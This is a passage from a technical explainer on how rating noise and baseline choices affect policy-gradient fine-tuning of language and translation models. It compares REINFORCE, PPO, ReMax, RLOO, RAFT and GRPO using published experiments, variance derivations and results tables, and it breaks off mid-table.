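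The last distortion imitated harsh and lenient raters by replacing s, now on a scale from 0 to 1, with s^ρ. The rater is harsh when ρ is above 1 and lenient when it is below 1. For most values of ρ, the model kept at least 90% of its gain. At ρ = 4, where a true score of 0.3 becomes 0.008, the gain in translation from Chinese fell by 35%.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that variance was the most damaging of the three, and this holds at realistic levels. Extreme harshness (ρ = 4) caused as large a loss as human-level noise (λ = 1), but only the noise level was fitted to real raters.

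The method still tolerated a lot of noise. At the starting average of 38, the simulated human rater's scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points, yet the model translating from German gained about 2 points in one pass. The noise has a mean of zero, and one pass contains about 2,600 updates with 64 ratings each, so most of it cancels. This also suggests that longer training would recover most of the missing 30%. Nguyen and colleagues ran five passes only with exact ratings, so they did not test this.

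The 20% figure is a share of the variance, which is equivalent to 45% of the standard deviation. A developer would need to average five independent ratings per translation to reach it with real raters. According to the budget calculation of Timor and colleagues, using those five ratings on five different translations would help at least as much.

These results are limited because the noise in each rating was independent of the noise in the others, so no simulated rater had consistent personal preferences and no type of translation misled all the raters at once. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real noise probably depends on the sentence. They also applied a noise level measured on human ratings to BLEU scores, which have a different distribution.

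The harsh and lenient raters' systematic bias was mild, because raising every score to the same power never changes which of two translations is rated higher. A preference for long answers can change that order, and these experiments give no evidence that REINFORCE would tolerate such a bias.

Over 95% of the sentences in the rating stage had already appeared, with their reference translations, in the first stage of training. The scores above therefore measure how much the model improved on sentences it had already trained on. On unseen test sentences, the gains from exact ratings were 1.8 and 0.9 BLEU points, and the three distortions had similar effects.

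### Ratings from students

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the simulated raters with people. They took 400 sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations of similar length but different quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared them in pairs, choosing the better one or stating no preference. Some items appeared twice to check whether each student judged them consistently.

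To measure agreement, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

For five-point ratings, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings. The numerator is this average for ratings of the same translation, and the denominator is the average for ratings drawn at random from the whole set. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and an α of 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance.

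Agreement between students was low for both kinds of rating, with α at 0.23 for five-point ratings and 0.24 for pairwise ones. Some of the disagreement on five-point ratings arose because students used different parts of the scale. Standardising each student's ratings (subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation) raised α to 0.28, but this correction can't be applied to pairwise choices. Individual students were somewhat more consistent in their pairwise ratings (0.51) than in their five-point ratings (0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant.

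An α of 0.28 means that only about 28% of the variance in the ratings comes from differences between translations. A single rating is therefore mostly noise. The reward models, however, learned from averages over all the students. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n ratings is

nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

which gives 0.86 for 16 students with an α of 0.28. So the labels were much better than the α suggests.

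Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model to predict the average five-point rating and another, using the Bradley-Terry model, to predict the pairwise choices. Because 800 translations is a small training set, they added 90,000 others from different texts, scored by BLEU. For each sentence, they then sampled five translations from the translation model and updated it with REINFORCE, using the running average reward as the baseline. The translation model scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks before this training. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with error-free simulated ratings of the same 800 translations.

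| Ratings behind the reward model | BLEU, single-translation ratings | BLEU, pairwise ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Students, unreliable raters removed | 28.1 | not reported |
| Error-free simulation | 28.2 | 27.8 |

The students' mistakes lowered the score by at most 0.1 points, far less than the small number of rated translations did. When the model could get an exact score for every translation it sampled, it reached 32.5, a gain of 5.5 points. Part of its advantage over training with the reward models came from the exact score being very close to the BLEU metric used in the final test, but most of the gap probably came from the poor quality of the reward models. Their scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 (five-point) and 0.1 (pairwise) with a standard measure of translation errors. The reward models' errors are fixed within a run, and they were a bigger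 problem than the raters' noise.

Removing unreliable raters raised α from 0.28 to 0.51 on the five-point task, but it did not help because it also left only eight students. By the formula above, the reliability of the average rose only from 0.86 to 0.89. On the pairwise task, the filter raised α from 0.24 to 0.39 but kept only five of the 14 students. The same formula, which is only a rough guide for pairwise choices, puts the reliability of the average at 0.81 before filtering and 0.76 after. The reward models followed this pattern, with the five-point model becoming slightly more accurate after filtering and the pairwise model slightly less.

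### Five-point or pairwise ratings

Five-point ratings beat pairwise comparisons by 0.3 BLEU points in this experiment, despite a common belief that people find comparisons easier. The students found pairs only slightly easier, and had trouble when two translations were similar or equally bad. A pair also yields one label for two translations, so the pairwise reward model had half as many labels. In the 2017 experiments by Kreutzer and colleagues, exact pairwise feedback improved the model by at most 1.8 points on news and 0.3 on TED talks, which was also less than with single scores. Telling the model only which translation was better worked about as well as telling it how much better.

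A later survey, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), said that five-point ratings had proved more reliable, with an α of 0.51 against 0.39. Those figures cover only the raters kept after filtering. With all the students included, the two formats were about equally reliable before standardising, and five-point ratings had a small advantage after it.

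Other evidence slightly favours comparisons. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in several ways. When the translators marked errors in one translation at a time, α was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. When they chose the better of two translations, it was 0.24 for both language pairs. It was highest, at 0.25 and 0.36, when they marked errors in two translations side by side. The systems were close in quality, which made agreement harder, but the figures show that low agreement is not limited to students.

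In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and chat assistant responses, and trained reward models with 70 billion parameters. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5%. Giving strong preferences more weight brought the Bradley-Terry model to 92.7%, and starting it from the ratings model brought it to 93.7%. The two formats carry partly different information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

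The format therefore seems to matter less than how many people rate each item and how the developer uses their answers. Still, according to Lambert, developers usually train on rankings and often keep ratings only as metadata.

### 148,000 ratings that did not help

The online marketplace eBay had far more than 800 ratings. Its users could give one to five stars to the Spanish translation of a product title, and Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) had 148,000 such ratings of 69,412 titles for *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* They could not let the model learn live, so they trained it on logged translations and their ratings. Their method, a relative of REINFORCE, makes logged translations more or less likely according to their ratings but never samples new ones.

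Training on the star ratings did not improve the model, which scored 28.4 BLEU before training and 28.2 after. When the researchers shuffled the stars so that each title had a random rating, the result was again 28.2, so the model had learned nothing from the real stars.

The same method reached 30.2 with simulated, error-free ratings of eBay titles, and shuffling those ratings removed the gain. In the student experiment, a nearly identical method gained half a point from just 800 rated translations, whether the ratings were human or simulated. Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that the star ratings were too unreliable to learn from.

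Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and the correlation between their average and the users' average was −0.05. The experts did not agree well with each other either (Fleiss' kappa was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their disagreement would weaken any correlation, but it would not normally reduce it to zero. The users had no instructions on what the stars meant, and may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase rather than the translation.

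If so, noise was not the main problem. Averaging more ratings gives a better estimate of what users were rating, but that doesn't help if they were rating the product rather than the translation of its title. The log also had only about two ratings per title, compared with 16 per translation in the student experiment, so any signal would have been hard to detect.

A more elaborate method, which also trained a reward model on the star ratings, failed. The reward model's score rose by 1.5 points, but BLEU stayed at 28.4 and a separate measure of errors got worse. The reward model was giving high scores to translations with serious faults, and the translation model learned to produce such translations.

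BLEU did improve, to 34.5, when the model was trained on all the logged translations as if they were correct, regardless of their star ratings. Training on only the five-star titles gave 34.4, and training on a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, with no significant difference among the three. The model was learning the style of product titles, and the ratings did not add to the improvement.

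This raised the question of whether rewards mattered in the other experiments. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) improved a German-to-English model from 30.31 to 30.73 BLEU with REINFORCE. They then gave every translation a reward of 1 and got 30.72. A constant reward has an expected gradient of zero, but without a baseline each update still makes the sampled words more likely. Words that were already likely are sampled most often, so the model becomes more confident, which alone can raise BLEU a little.

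Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that how much rewards matter depends on how much the model has left to learn. On text similar to the model's training data, even the best method gained only about half a point. When they moved a model to a new domain, a constant reward gained nothing, real rewards raised BLEU from 20.4 to 22.6, and real rewards with an average baseline raised it to 24.5. Rewards therefore matter, but a model with little to gain can look robust to bad feedback because it was not learning much from good feedback. Training with shuffled or constant rewards is a simple way to check for this.

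### From translation models to present language models

Nguyen and colleagues measured tolerance to fresh noise, which standard RLHF has little of. The student experiment is closer to standard RLHF because its policy also learned from a reward model with fixed errors.

Nguyen and colleagues used networks with one layer of 500 units, and the reward models in the student experiment had to learn almost from nothing what makes a good translation. Wang and colleagues started from a pre-trained model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on five-point helpfulness ratings and then on just 6,766 preference pairs, and the resulting reward model was good enough to improve a chat assistant with REINFORCE. A shortage of labels, which held back the student experiment, is therefore less of an obstacle now, so mistakes in the labels may account for a larger share of the remaining error.

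Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators compare each pair, kept the three most similar answers, and dropped pairs on which the annotators still disagreed or had no clear favourite. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of that rise is automatic, because discarding the answers that disagree always increases agreement.

The starting model is also much stronger today, which affects noise tolerance in two opposite ways. REINFORCE can only reinforce what the policy samples. In simulations by Choshen and colleagues, it made the best word the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if that word had started in second place. A stronger model samples good responses more often, so it has more to learn from. But its samples may also be closer in quality. If the typical gap between two responses halves and the raters are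 as noisy as before, it takes four times as many ratings to tell the responses apart equally well. The 20% that Nguyen and colleagues found harmless therefore applies to their models and sentences, and a current language model could tolerate more or less.

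## 2019 to 2024: from PPO back to REINFORCE

The machine translation researchers used REINFORCE, but the developers of InstructGPT chose PPO, which became the standard algorithm for RLHF. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had designed PPO for simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). In those settings, a policy usually starts out random and one bad update can ruin it. PPO protects against this with a learned value function, which lowers the variance of the gradient estimate, and with clipping, which limits how far the policy moves on one batch of samples. From 2023 on, several groups found that they could fine-tune language models without a value function or clipping.

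### The value function and λ

REINFORCE gives every token in a response the same advantage. PPO gives each token its own, using the value function's running prediction of the final reward. Write V_t for the prediction just before token t. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out how to combine these predictions. In RLHF, where later rewards usually count in full, their formula is

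δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

Here A_t is the advantage of token t, and r_t is the reward at that token, which is zero before the last token if we ignore the KL penalty. The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model is writing the student's email and the value function predicts a final reward of 0.5. The model writes "apologise" next, and the prediction rises to 0.9. The finished email scores 1.8. With λ = 0, the advantage of "apologise" is the change in the prediction, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3.

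At λ = 1 the value function serves only as a baseline, so inaccurate predictions don't bias the gradient estimate. But the advantage of "apologise" then includes the randomness of every word that came after it. At λ = 0 that randomness is gone, but any error in the predictions biases the gradient. The 2015 paper calls bias worse than variance, since a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited samples. Values in between are a compromise, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 0.95 as a common starting point. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) reports that in simulated robots, smaller values of λ gave faster early progress and larger ones gave better final results.

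In RLHF, λ = 0.95 differs from REINFORCE more than it appears to. The advantage of a token n places before the end gives the final reward a weight of λⁿ, which is 0.36 for n = 20 and 0.006 for n = 100. Updates for the early tokens of a long response therefore depend almost entirely on the value function's predictions rather than on the score of the response itself.

This also reduces the effect of rating errors. An error ε in the final reward reaches a token n positions before the end as λⁿ ε, so if all the tokens of a 100-token response contribute equally to E[|s|²], setting λ to 0.95 removes about 90% of the variance that rating noise adds. No baseline can remove this variance, as the 1992 analysis showed. The value function also learns from noisy ratings, but it averages over many of them. The drawback is that the policy now depends on how accurate those averages are.

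### Clipping

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that produced the responses, so PPO multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio w, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the old policy sampled it. The objective for one token is

min(w A, clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c) A)

where the clip function moves any w outside the range to its nearest end, and c is a small number such as 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, there is nothing more to gain from raising its probability above 0.12. If the advantage was negative, there is nothing to gain from going below 0.08. The minimum ensures that a token that has moved in the wrong direction can still move back.

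The 2017 paper reports average scores on seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With c = 0.2, the average was 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, it was −0.39, because the policy ended up far worse than random on one task. However, clipping does not reduce the effect of a wrong rating on the first step, because w is then exactly 1.

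### Cheaper baselines

The value function is usually another large network. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters. The value model and everything needed to train it took up 46% of the GPU memory, compared with 4% for the reward model. A method that drops the value model needs another baseline.

The baseline that takes the least computation is the moving average of all past rewards, which the translation experiments used. Its drawback is that it is the same for every prompt. In one batch, Li and colleagues saw rewards from −14.25 to 7.25, and after a full pass through the data, rewards still ranged from about −8 to 8. Some of that spread is between responses to the same prompt, but a request for a short story and a question about a capital city also tend to get different rewards. If the mean reward varies between prompts with a standard deviation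 of τ, using a single average adds about τ² E[|s|²] to the variance of each sample, as much as rating noise with σ = τ would add.

ReMax instead generates a second response to the same prompt by always picking the most likely next token, and uses the reward of this "greedy" response as the baseline. The greedy response does not depend on the sampled one, so the gradient stays unbiased. The baseline also adapts as the policy changes during training. In the two-reply example from 1992, it works nearly as well as the mean reward when the policy is confident. At p = 0.9, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate is 3 times the gradient with the greedy baseline and 2.7 times with the mean reward.

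Li and colleagues also looked for cases in which the greedy baseline is worse than no baseline. For two possible responses with positive rewards r₁ > r₂, a direct calculation shows that the greedy baseline lowers the variance as long as the probability of the better response is below 0.5 + 0.5 r₂ / (r₁ − r₂). The paper prints r₁ in the numerator instead of r₂, which would make the condition true in every case and contradict the paper's discussion. With rewards of 10 and 9, the limit is above 1, so the baseline always helps. With rewards of 1 and 0.1, it stops helping once the better response has a probability of about 56%, because zero is then already a good baseline.

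The ReMax paper trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues with ReMax, PPO and DPO, and used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model with the starting model on 805 prompts. ReMax won 81.4% of its comparisons, PPO 78.3% and DPO 68.3%. ReMax also trained about 1.6 times as fast as PPO.

The third option needs no special response. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, sampled several outputs for each input and used the others as the baseline for each one. Their task was to find short routes through 20 cities, and the method needed less data for the same performance. The formula itself is older: Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement*, credit it to Mnih and Rezende (2016). Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to RLHF as RLOO:

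ĝ = (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − mean of the other k − 1 rewards) sᵢ

If four versions of the student's email score 1.8, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.0, RLOO's baseline for the first is the average of the other three, 0.73, so its advantage is 1.07. The second has an advantage of −1.07, and the other two have zero. Unlike ReMax, RLOO uses every response it generates for training.

### What rating noise costs RLOO

A baseline made of ratings contains rating errors. Suppose that each reward carries fresh noise with variance σ². The advantage of response i then contains its own error minus the average error of the others:

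εᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) Σ εⱼ, summed over j ≠ i

The errors are independent, so this has a variance of σ² + σ²/(k − 1) = σ² k/(k − 1).

The noise in one response's advantage is correlated with the noise in another's, since each error appears in all k advantages. This turns out not to matter. In the variance of the sum, every such correlation is multiplied by the product sᵢ · sⱼ of two independent score vectors, and that product averages to zero. So the k noise terms add up as if they were unrelated, and averaging them divides the variance by k:

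added variance = (1/k) · σ² k/(k − 1) · E[|s|²] = σ² E[|s|²] / (k − 1)

With an exact baseline, rating noise would add σ² E[|s|²] / k to the variance of the gradient estimate. Noise in the baseline therefore multiplies this added variance by k/(k − 1), which is 2 for two responses, 1.33 for four and 1.14 for eight.

ReMax is more sensitive to rating noise. Its advantage contains two rating errors, one from the sampled response and one from the greedy response used as the baseline, and both multiply the same score vector instead of being spread over several. The table compares the methods first for one prompt and then for the same total number of ratings, since a method that uses fewer ratings per prompt can cover more prompts.

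| Baseline | Ratings per prompt | Added variance per prompt, in units of σ² E[\|s\|²] | Added variance for equal total ratings (moving average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReMax | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| RLOO, k = 8 | 8 | 0.14 | 1.14 |

The moving average looks best here because it averages so many past ratings that its own noise is negligible, but it adds τ² for the differences between prompts. Counting only these two sources, it beats RLOO at k = 2 if σ is larger than τ, and at k = 8 only if σ is more than about 2.6 times τ. An ordinary reward model has no fresh noise, so the prompt-specific baselines have the advantage.

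*Shrinking the Variance* (2025) moves each prompt's leave-one-out mean part of the way towards the average over other prompts, which makes the baseline less variable when k, the number of responses per prompt, is small. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model trained on 700,000 preference pairs, this beat the plain RLOO baseline on all three chat benchmarks. Rating noise would be a reason to move the mean further, because it makes the mean of a few responses less reliable.

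### Back to Basics

Ahmadian and colleagues set out to show that RLHF does not need PPO's extra components. They trained Pythia-6.9B on two preference datasets, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts, 93,000 pairs) and HH (112,000 pairs), and trained Llama-7B on HH only.

"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) first trained Llama-7B on HH using PPO with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase, so the best setting was λ = 1, which has the highest variance and no bias from the value function. The paper's explanation is that a pre-trained and fine-tuned model already writes sensible text, so its gradient estimates vary much less than those of a random policy, and there is little reason to accept bias in exchange for lower variance.

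That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the alternative that the value function was inaccurate. At λ = 0.95, the advantage estimates for the early tokens of a long response depend almost completely on the value function. The reward model was also deterministic, so the final rating had no noise, which is the source of variance that a low λ removes best. If people rated the responses live, a λ below 1 might reduce variance enough to justify its bias.

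*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) next removed PPO's clipping, which did no harm. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch on average. The paper then also removed the ratio w and kept λ at 1. This turns PPO into REINFORCE with a learned baseline for each token, which the paper calls vanilla policy gradient. If anything, the reward went up slightly. Training took only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy had little time to drift from the one that produced the samples. The result is therefore weaker evidence about training that reuses each batch many times.

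For the main comparison, GPT-4 judged responses to 1,000 test prompts against the human-written summaries in TL;DR or the preferred responses in HH. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
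| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Vanilla policy gradient beat PPO by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points, and RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1. REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline, which treats the whole response as one action, did at least as well as the version with a learned baseline for each token. This supports the view that a single reward per response is enough. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points per figure, so gaps such as 70.7 against 70.4 are too small to be meaningful. Chance could also explain why RLOO did better with two responses than with four on HH with Pythia.

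The 32.0 for PPO looks like the result of a run that went wrong. The PPO-trained Llama model wrote 16.5 tokens per response on average, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO, and such short answers are unlikely to seem more helpful. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. Li and colleagues used a similar model and the same dialogues, and found PPO only 3.1 points behind ReMax. There is good evidence that simpler methods can match PPO, but a gap of 20 or 30 points probably reflects tuning as well as the algorithm.

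### RAFT and the noise test

RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is simpler still. The policy samples k responses and trains on the one the reward model scores highest, as if it were a correct answer written by a person. RAFT ignores the other responses and the size of the rewards. With the same number of samples, RLOO had the higher win rate in every column of the table, though with four responses the lead on HH was within sampling error.

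Ahmadian and colleagues then tested RLOO and RAFT with noisy rewards. They added normally distributed noise to each reward model score, with σ = 1, 3 or 5, and tracked the reward without the noise. Both methods lost reward, but RAFT lost far more than RLOO at σ = 3 and σ = 5. They concluded that RLOO is relatively robust to noise.

A small calculation shows why noise weakens RAFT. When two responses have true rewards that differ by 1, RAFT trains on the one with the higher noisy score, and its step is the same size whether the scores differ by 0.01 or 10. It always picks the better response without noise, but with noise it picks the worse one 24% of the time at σ = 1, 41% at σ = 3 and 44% at σ = 5. Its average push towards the better response is proportional to the share of right picks minus the share of wrong picks, so at σ = 5 only 11% of the noiseless push is left, and more samples do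 not restore it.

RLOO multiplies the update by the gap in noisy rewards. Noise makes individual updates erratic but doesn't change their mean, because the gap still averages 1. At σ = 5, the standard deviation of the gap is 7.1, so averaging about 50 such pairs reduces the noise to the size of the signal, and training runs contain many thousands of pairs.

At σ = 3 and σ = 5, the noise was probably about as strong as in single human ratings, or stronger. In the HH experiments with Llama, the rewards of RLOO's responses had a variance of about 3. If the noise test used rewards on a similar scale, true differences made up about 75% of the variance in the noisy scores at σ = 1, 25% at σ = 3 and 11% at σ = 5. In the student translation experiment, they made up 28% of the variance in single five-point ratings.

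### How robust RLOO is

Losing less reward than RAFT is weak evidence of robustness to noise, because RAFT keeps only the top-ranked response and is therefore unusually sensitive to ranking errors. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test PPO, DPO or REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline under added noise. By the formulas above, rating noise should affect REINFORCE with a moving average somewhat less than RLOO with few responses. It should affect PPO with a low λ even less, but the low λ adds bias.

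The test also measured success by training reward, so it shows that RLOO can still increase the reward model's scores when noise partly hides them. It does not show whether people would prefer the resulting responses, because the study reports no win rates for the noisy runs. The study also states that over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, was not examined.

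Gaussian noise drawn anew for each reward is the easiest kind of error for any REINFORCE-style method to handle, because it averages out. RLOO would optimize for the errors that wrong preference labels leave in a reward model just as much as for the true reward.

Finally, the argument about strong starting models does not apply to rating noise, because a strong start shortens the score vectors only a little. Ahmadian and colleagues measured their Llama model's token probabilities before reinforcement learning. After the first token, the most likely token had a probability of about 60% on average, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens together had more than 90%. For the logits of one token, the expected squared length of the score vector, E[|s|²], equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This is almost exactly 1 for a model that picks tokens uniformly at random, and between 0.40 and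 0.64 for a model whose top probability averages 60%. By this measure, the strong start reduces the variance from rating noise by a factor of 2.5 at most.

Li and colleagues make a related distinction between external randomness, which comes from the environment, and internal randomness, which comes from the policy's own sampling. They argue that RLHF has no external randomness because each token changes the text deterministically and the reward function is fixed. Noisy live ratings would reintroduce it. They also found that internal randomness alone caused trouble for REINFORCE without a baseline in large language models, so variance can still be a problem when rewards are exact.

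### Later comparisons

*Back-to-Basics Revisited*, a 2024 workshop paper, announced a benchmark of sixteen RLHF algorithms with much more tuning. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, appear to be reporting the finished version. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on TL;DR and HH in over 3,500 runs, trying three values each for three settings of every algorithm. A larger Gemma model then compared the results with the starting model:

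| Method | Win rate, TL;DR | Win rate, HH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO, with new preferences collected during training | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Best-of-N cloning, which is close to RAFT | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

PPO again did worse than REINFORCE, this time after equal tuning. But each figure comes from only 200 prompts, so the sampling error is about 3.5 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. The gap of 10 or 11 points between PPO and REINFORCE with a baseline is probably real, but the gain from the baseline itself, 5 points on one task and 2 on the other, could be chance. Spangher and colleagues did not test RLOO or add noise to the rewards. For both versions of REINFORCE, the best learning rate on every task was the smallest one they tried. This is consistent with variance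 still being a problem, since small steps average over more samples, but small steps also keep the policy near its starting point.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared RAFT and REINFORCE on mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so there is almost no rating noise. RAFT++ is their version of RAFT with PPO's ratio and clipping. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

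| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 14.0% |
| RAFT | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| RAFT++ | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 52.9% | 23.4% |
| PPO | 51.8% | 27.0% |
| GRPO | 53.9% | 29.4% |

RAFT is competitive when the checker is reliable, which is consistent with the explanation that noise hurts RAFT by making it pick the wrong response. REINFORCE without a baseline performed worse than PPO on the Llama model, so simpler methods are not always better.

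Apart from scaling and an adjustment for length, RAFT++ is REINFORCE with a baseline of −1 instead of 0. It trains only on correct answers, which gives them a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0. Since the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, those weights equal (r + 1)/2. If the training problems were about as hard as the benchmarks, the Llama model's mean reward under REINFORCE stayed below −0.5, closer to −1 than to 0, while the Qwen model's soon rose above −0.5. This is consistent with the results, since the method whose baseline was nearer to the mean did better in both cases, RAFT++ with Llama and REINFORCE, narrowly, with Qwen.

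But lower variance can't be the whole explanation. When Xiong and colleagues subtracted each prompt's mean reward on the Llama model, the reward did not improve and the policy moved further from its starting point. Discarding prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong helped most. In plain REINFORCE, such a prompt makes every sampled answer less likely without identifying a better one. Subtracting the mean also gives these prompts zero weight, so it should have brought much of the same benefit. Xiong and colleagues do not explain why it didn't.

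They also disagree with Ahmadian and colleagues about clipping. RAFT with the ratio w but without clipping did worse than plain RAFT. They suggest that clipping is rare but acts on the tokens whose probabilities have moved furthest, where an unlimited update does the most damage, so a low clipping rate does not show that clipping is unnecessary.

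## 2024 to 2026: scoring each response against its group

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 to train DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics. Like RLOO, it compares the rewards of k responses to the same prompt, but it also rescales the differences:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / sd

Here m and sd are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The code adds a tiny constant to sd to avoid dividing by zero.

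### The same four rewards under RLOO and GRPO

The four versions of the student's email scored 1.8, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.0. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.57.

| Reward | RLOO | GRPO without the division | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | −1.07 | −0.80 | −1.41 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first difference between the methods is that GRPO's mean includes the response's own reward. This breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled response, but it does little harm. If mᵢ is the mean of the other k − 1 rewards, then m = (rᵢ + (k − 1) mᵢ) / k, and so

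rᵢ − m = ((k − 1)/k) (rᵢ − mᵢ)

Without the division, GRPO is therefore RLOO scaled by (k − 1)/k, which is 3/4 here. This factor is the same for every response and prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate compensates for it.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters more, because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt. After this division, the squared advantages in a group always average 1, whether the rewards were 5 points apart or 0.05.

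### When the rewards differ only by noise

Suppose four replies are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.05. The scores might be 1.03, 0.95, 1.06 and 0.96. RLOO's advantages are then 0.04, −0.07, 0.08 and −0.05, so the noise stays about the same size. GRPO's are 0.65, −1.08, 1.29 and −0.86. The third reply gets nearly the same advantage as the best email in the first example, which really was better than the others.

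Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales signal and noise equally within one prompt, so their ratio does not change. The division does harm when a batch combines several prompts. Suppose a batch has two prompts, both with reward noise of standard deviation 0.05. The true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt, and all responses to the second are equally good. Noise makes up about 0.5% of the batch's total squared advantage without the division and about 50% with it, because the division makes the second prompt count as much as the first.

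Unrelated errors still largely cancel over many samples, but a systematic bias does not. Suppose the reward model adds 0.05 points to long replies, and a group contains two long and two short replies of equal quality. RLOO's advantages are ±0.03, but GRPO's are ±1, the same as if the long replies were 5 points better. On prompts where quality doesn't vary, no quality difference offsets the bias, so under GRPO even a tiny bias affects the update as much as a large one.

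Score differences within a group may often be small. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, analysed a reward model's scores for answers to mathematics problems. The standard deviation was 1.165 over all responses but about 0.165 within a typical group. GRPO multiplies the differences in such a group by about six. How much of the 0.165 was error is unknown.

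### One success among eight answers

GRPO's largest possible advantage is √(k − 1). A response receives it when all the others have the same, lower reward. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single success in a group of eight has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33 to be measured against, so its advantage is 0.875 / 0.33 = √7, or about 2.65. (Code that computes the standard deviation with k − 1 in the denominator gives 2.47.)

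Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the size of the update. The reason is that the group's contribution to the gradient simplifies to

sd × (mean score vector of the successes − mean score vector of the failures)

Without the division, the factor in front is sd². The last two columns give this factor for groups of eight:

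| Successes | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Factor with the division | Factor without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
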